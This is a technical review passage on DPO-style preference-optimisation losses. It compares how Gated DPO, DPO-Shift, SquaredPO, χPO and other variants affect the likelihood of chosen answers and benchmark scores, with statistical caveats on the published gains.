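| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
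| Gated DPO, whole answer | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 | 8.90 |

Gating also made the chosen answers more likely in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. This supports the idea that training against already improbable answers causes much of the damage.

Gated training also opened a smaller gap, which may mean it optimised less, but a smaller gap is not enough to protect the answers. Ordinary DPO after extended SFT widened the gap by only 8.86 and still made both the chosen and the unrelated answers much less likely. The gate also keeps the margin inside σ small, so the loss takes longer to level off and the push in favour of the chosen answers lasts longer. The gains may come from this as well as from the weaker push against rejected answers.

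DPO-Shift had a much smaller effect in this comparison than in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Its effect depends on the factor and the model, so one result for Pythia-410M does not refute their findings.

### Changing the divergence

The remedies so far add to the DPO loss or reweight it. Pipano and colleagues instead start from the RLHF objective and replace its KL penalty. They put another function $f(t)$ in place of the $t\log t$ in the KL divergence, where $t$ is again an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. The derivation of DPO then leads to

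$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)\big]$$

For smooth functions $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, they prove that the derivation works if and only if $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. The optimum then gives every answer a nonzero probability. Earlier work also required $f$ to be convex, but they show that this is unnecessary.

A second condition, concerning displacement, is that the function must have its lowest point at $t=1$ or above. For KL divergence the lowest point is at $1/e$, which gives the 37% bound described earlier. Pipano and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary to rule out such solutions, but not that it is sufficient to prevent displacement.

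Their own choice, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{t_w}\log t_w-\frac{\beta}{t_l}\log t_l\right)\right]$$

This is DPO with a separate penalty weight, $\beta/t$, for each answer. If a chosen answer's probability falls to a tenth of its reference value, its penalty weight becomes ten times as large, which pushes the probability back up.

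In the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Reddit summaries, 4.21% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability through all four epochs, compared with 99.63% under DPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the figures were 1.64% and 35.57% under DPO. Chosen answers still lost probability on average, but much less than under DPO.

The effect on the summaries was less impressive. GPT-4 compared them with the reference model's. χPO, in the third column, is a method Huang and colleagues (2025) designed to avoid overoptimisation.

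| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline seen with DPO, but its summaries were hardly better than those of the model before training. After one epoch, the three methods had nearly identical scores on two general benchmarks.

Part of SquaredPO's stability could come from weaker optimisation rather than a better choice of divergence, because its loss may require less change to the model. With β = 0.01, the value in these experiments, a margin of 2.2 reduces the loss to about 0.11. If the chosen answer's log-probability stays the same, DPO reaches that margin only after the rejected answer's log-probability falls by about 220, whereas SquaredPO needs a fall of about 4. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model would help to separate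 the two explanations. Pipano and colleagues also used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which might do better with other settings.

χPO adds $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ to the KL function. The extra term matters most for answers that the trained model favours far more than the reference model did. At $t=100$ it is about 4,900, compared with 460 for the KL function. The method is pessimistic in this sense, because it demands a very large reward before it lets an answer gain so much. Its function is lowest at 0.57, between those of DPO and SquaredPO, and its win rate after four epochs was between theirs too. That order fits the theory, but three methods on one dataset are a weak test.

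### When more probable chosen answers are better

Most of these methods keep the chosen answers more probable than DPO does. If the fall itself made answers worse, the methods that prevent it best should also produce the best answers. Yang and colleagues tested this in the most detail, because they trained with many values of the factor $c$. GPT-4o scored the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations.

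| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $c=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $c=0.75$ | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| DPO-Shift, $c=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $c=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The smallest factor kept the chosen answers most probable and gave the lowest scores of any preference-trained model. Moderate factors helped Llama slightly. For Qwen, no fixed factor improved on DPO, but raising the factor gradually from 0.95 to 1 did, with a score of 7.04. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with only 80 conversations.

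At $c=0.95$, the model trained with DPO-Shift gave each token of the chosen answers in held-out UltraFeedback pairs a typical probability of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the DPO model. However, Llama's MT-Bench score was slightly lower with DPO-Shift than with DPO.

Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $c$ was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and was told to consider how closely each model's answer resembled it. This favours methods that keep the reference answers probable, whether or not their answers are more useful. Mouiche and Bahi's gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated versions in each of the 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. But all 32 used the same 30 prompts, and with one verdict per prompt, a single win rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage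 points.

There are good reasons to expect the probability of the chosen answers to fall somewhat as a model improves. A model that has already learned to imitate those answers can change only by moving away from them, and Rafailov and colleagues found the best summaries after a moderate fall. The weak results at $c=0.5$ also suggest that models need the push against rejected answers to learn the preference well, even though it makes the chosen answers somewhat less likely.

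Reports of harm come mainly from tasks with fewer acceptable answers. A post has many good summaries, so probability lost by one can easily go to another. A mathematics problem usually has one correct result, and once a model has started a refusal, few continuations are both different and safe. Pal and colleagues developed DPO-Positive in response to near-identical mathematical solutions, and in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, adding an SFT term prevented the harm. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites Pollanen (2026), who varied β for a Llama model on logic tasks and found a correlation of −0.91 between its preference margin and its reasoning ability. Lowering β changes much more than the chosen answers' probability, so this correlation does not identify the cause.

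### Comparing DPO variants

Researchers usually test a new loss on their own choice of models and data, which makes published gains hard to compare. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each of 20 losses from the DPO family, using the same code and data. Li tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers.

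The 20 losses included DPO, which left 19 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one of 19 useless variants would appear to make a difference by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and required a p-value below 0.0026.

No variant, including DPO-Positive, was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss, came closest with a gain of 4.1 percentage points (p = 0.013). SimPO, which uses no reference model, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

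The variants may still differ in quality. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so with five runs each, a variant as stable as ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's SFT component may therefore have helped by an amount too small for the experiment to confirm.

Li also found that a bug had kept the random seed from affecting the supervised and preference training runs. Reruns of five algorithms after the bug was fixed gave the same ranking, but they did not cover all 20 variants.

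Rankings also changed with the model and the test. SimPO was the worst of the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on the harder MATH problems. A remedy that does nothing for a small model on school mathematics could therefore still help a larger model, or help in safety training, which Li did not test.

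One later variant does show gains that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method with binary DPO in 21 combinations of model and dataset, and every p-value is below 0.0001, against a corrected threshold of 0.0024. The method learns from graded utility scores, whereas ordinary preference pairs record only which answer won. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the labels, which a new loss on the same pairs cannot add.
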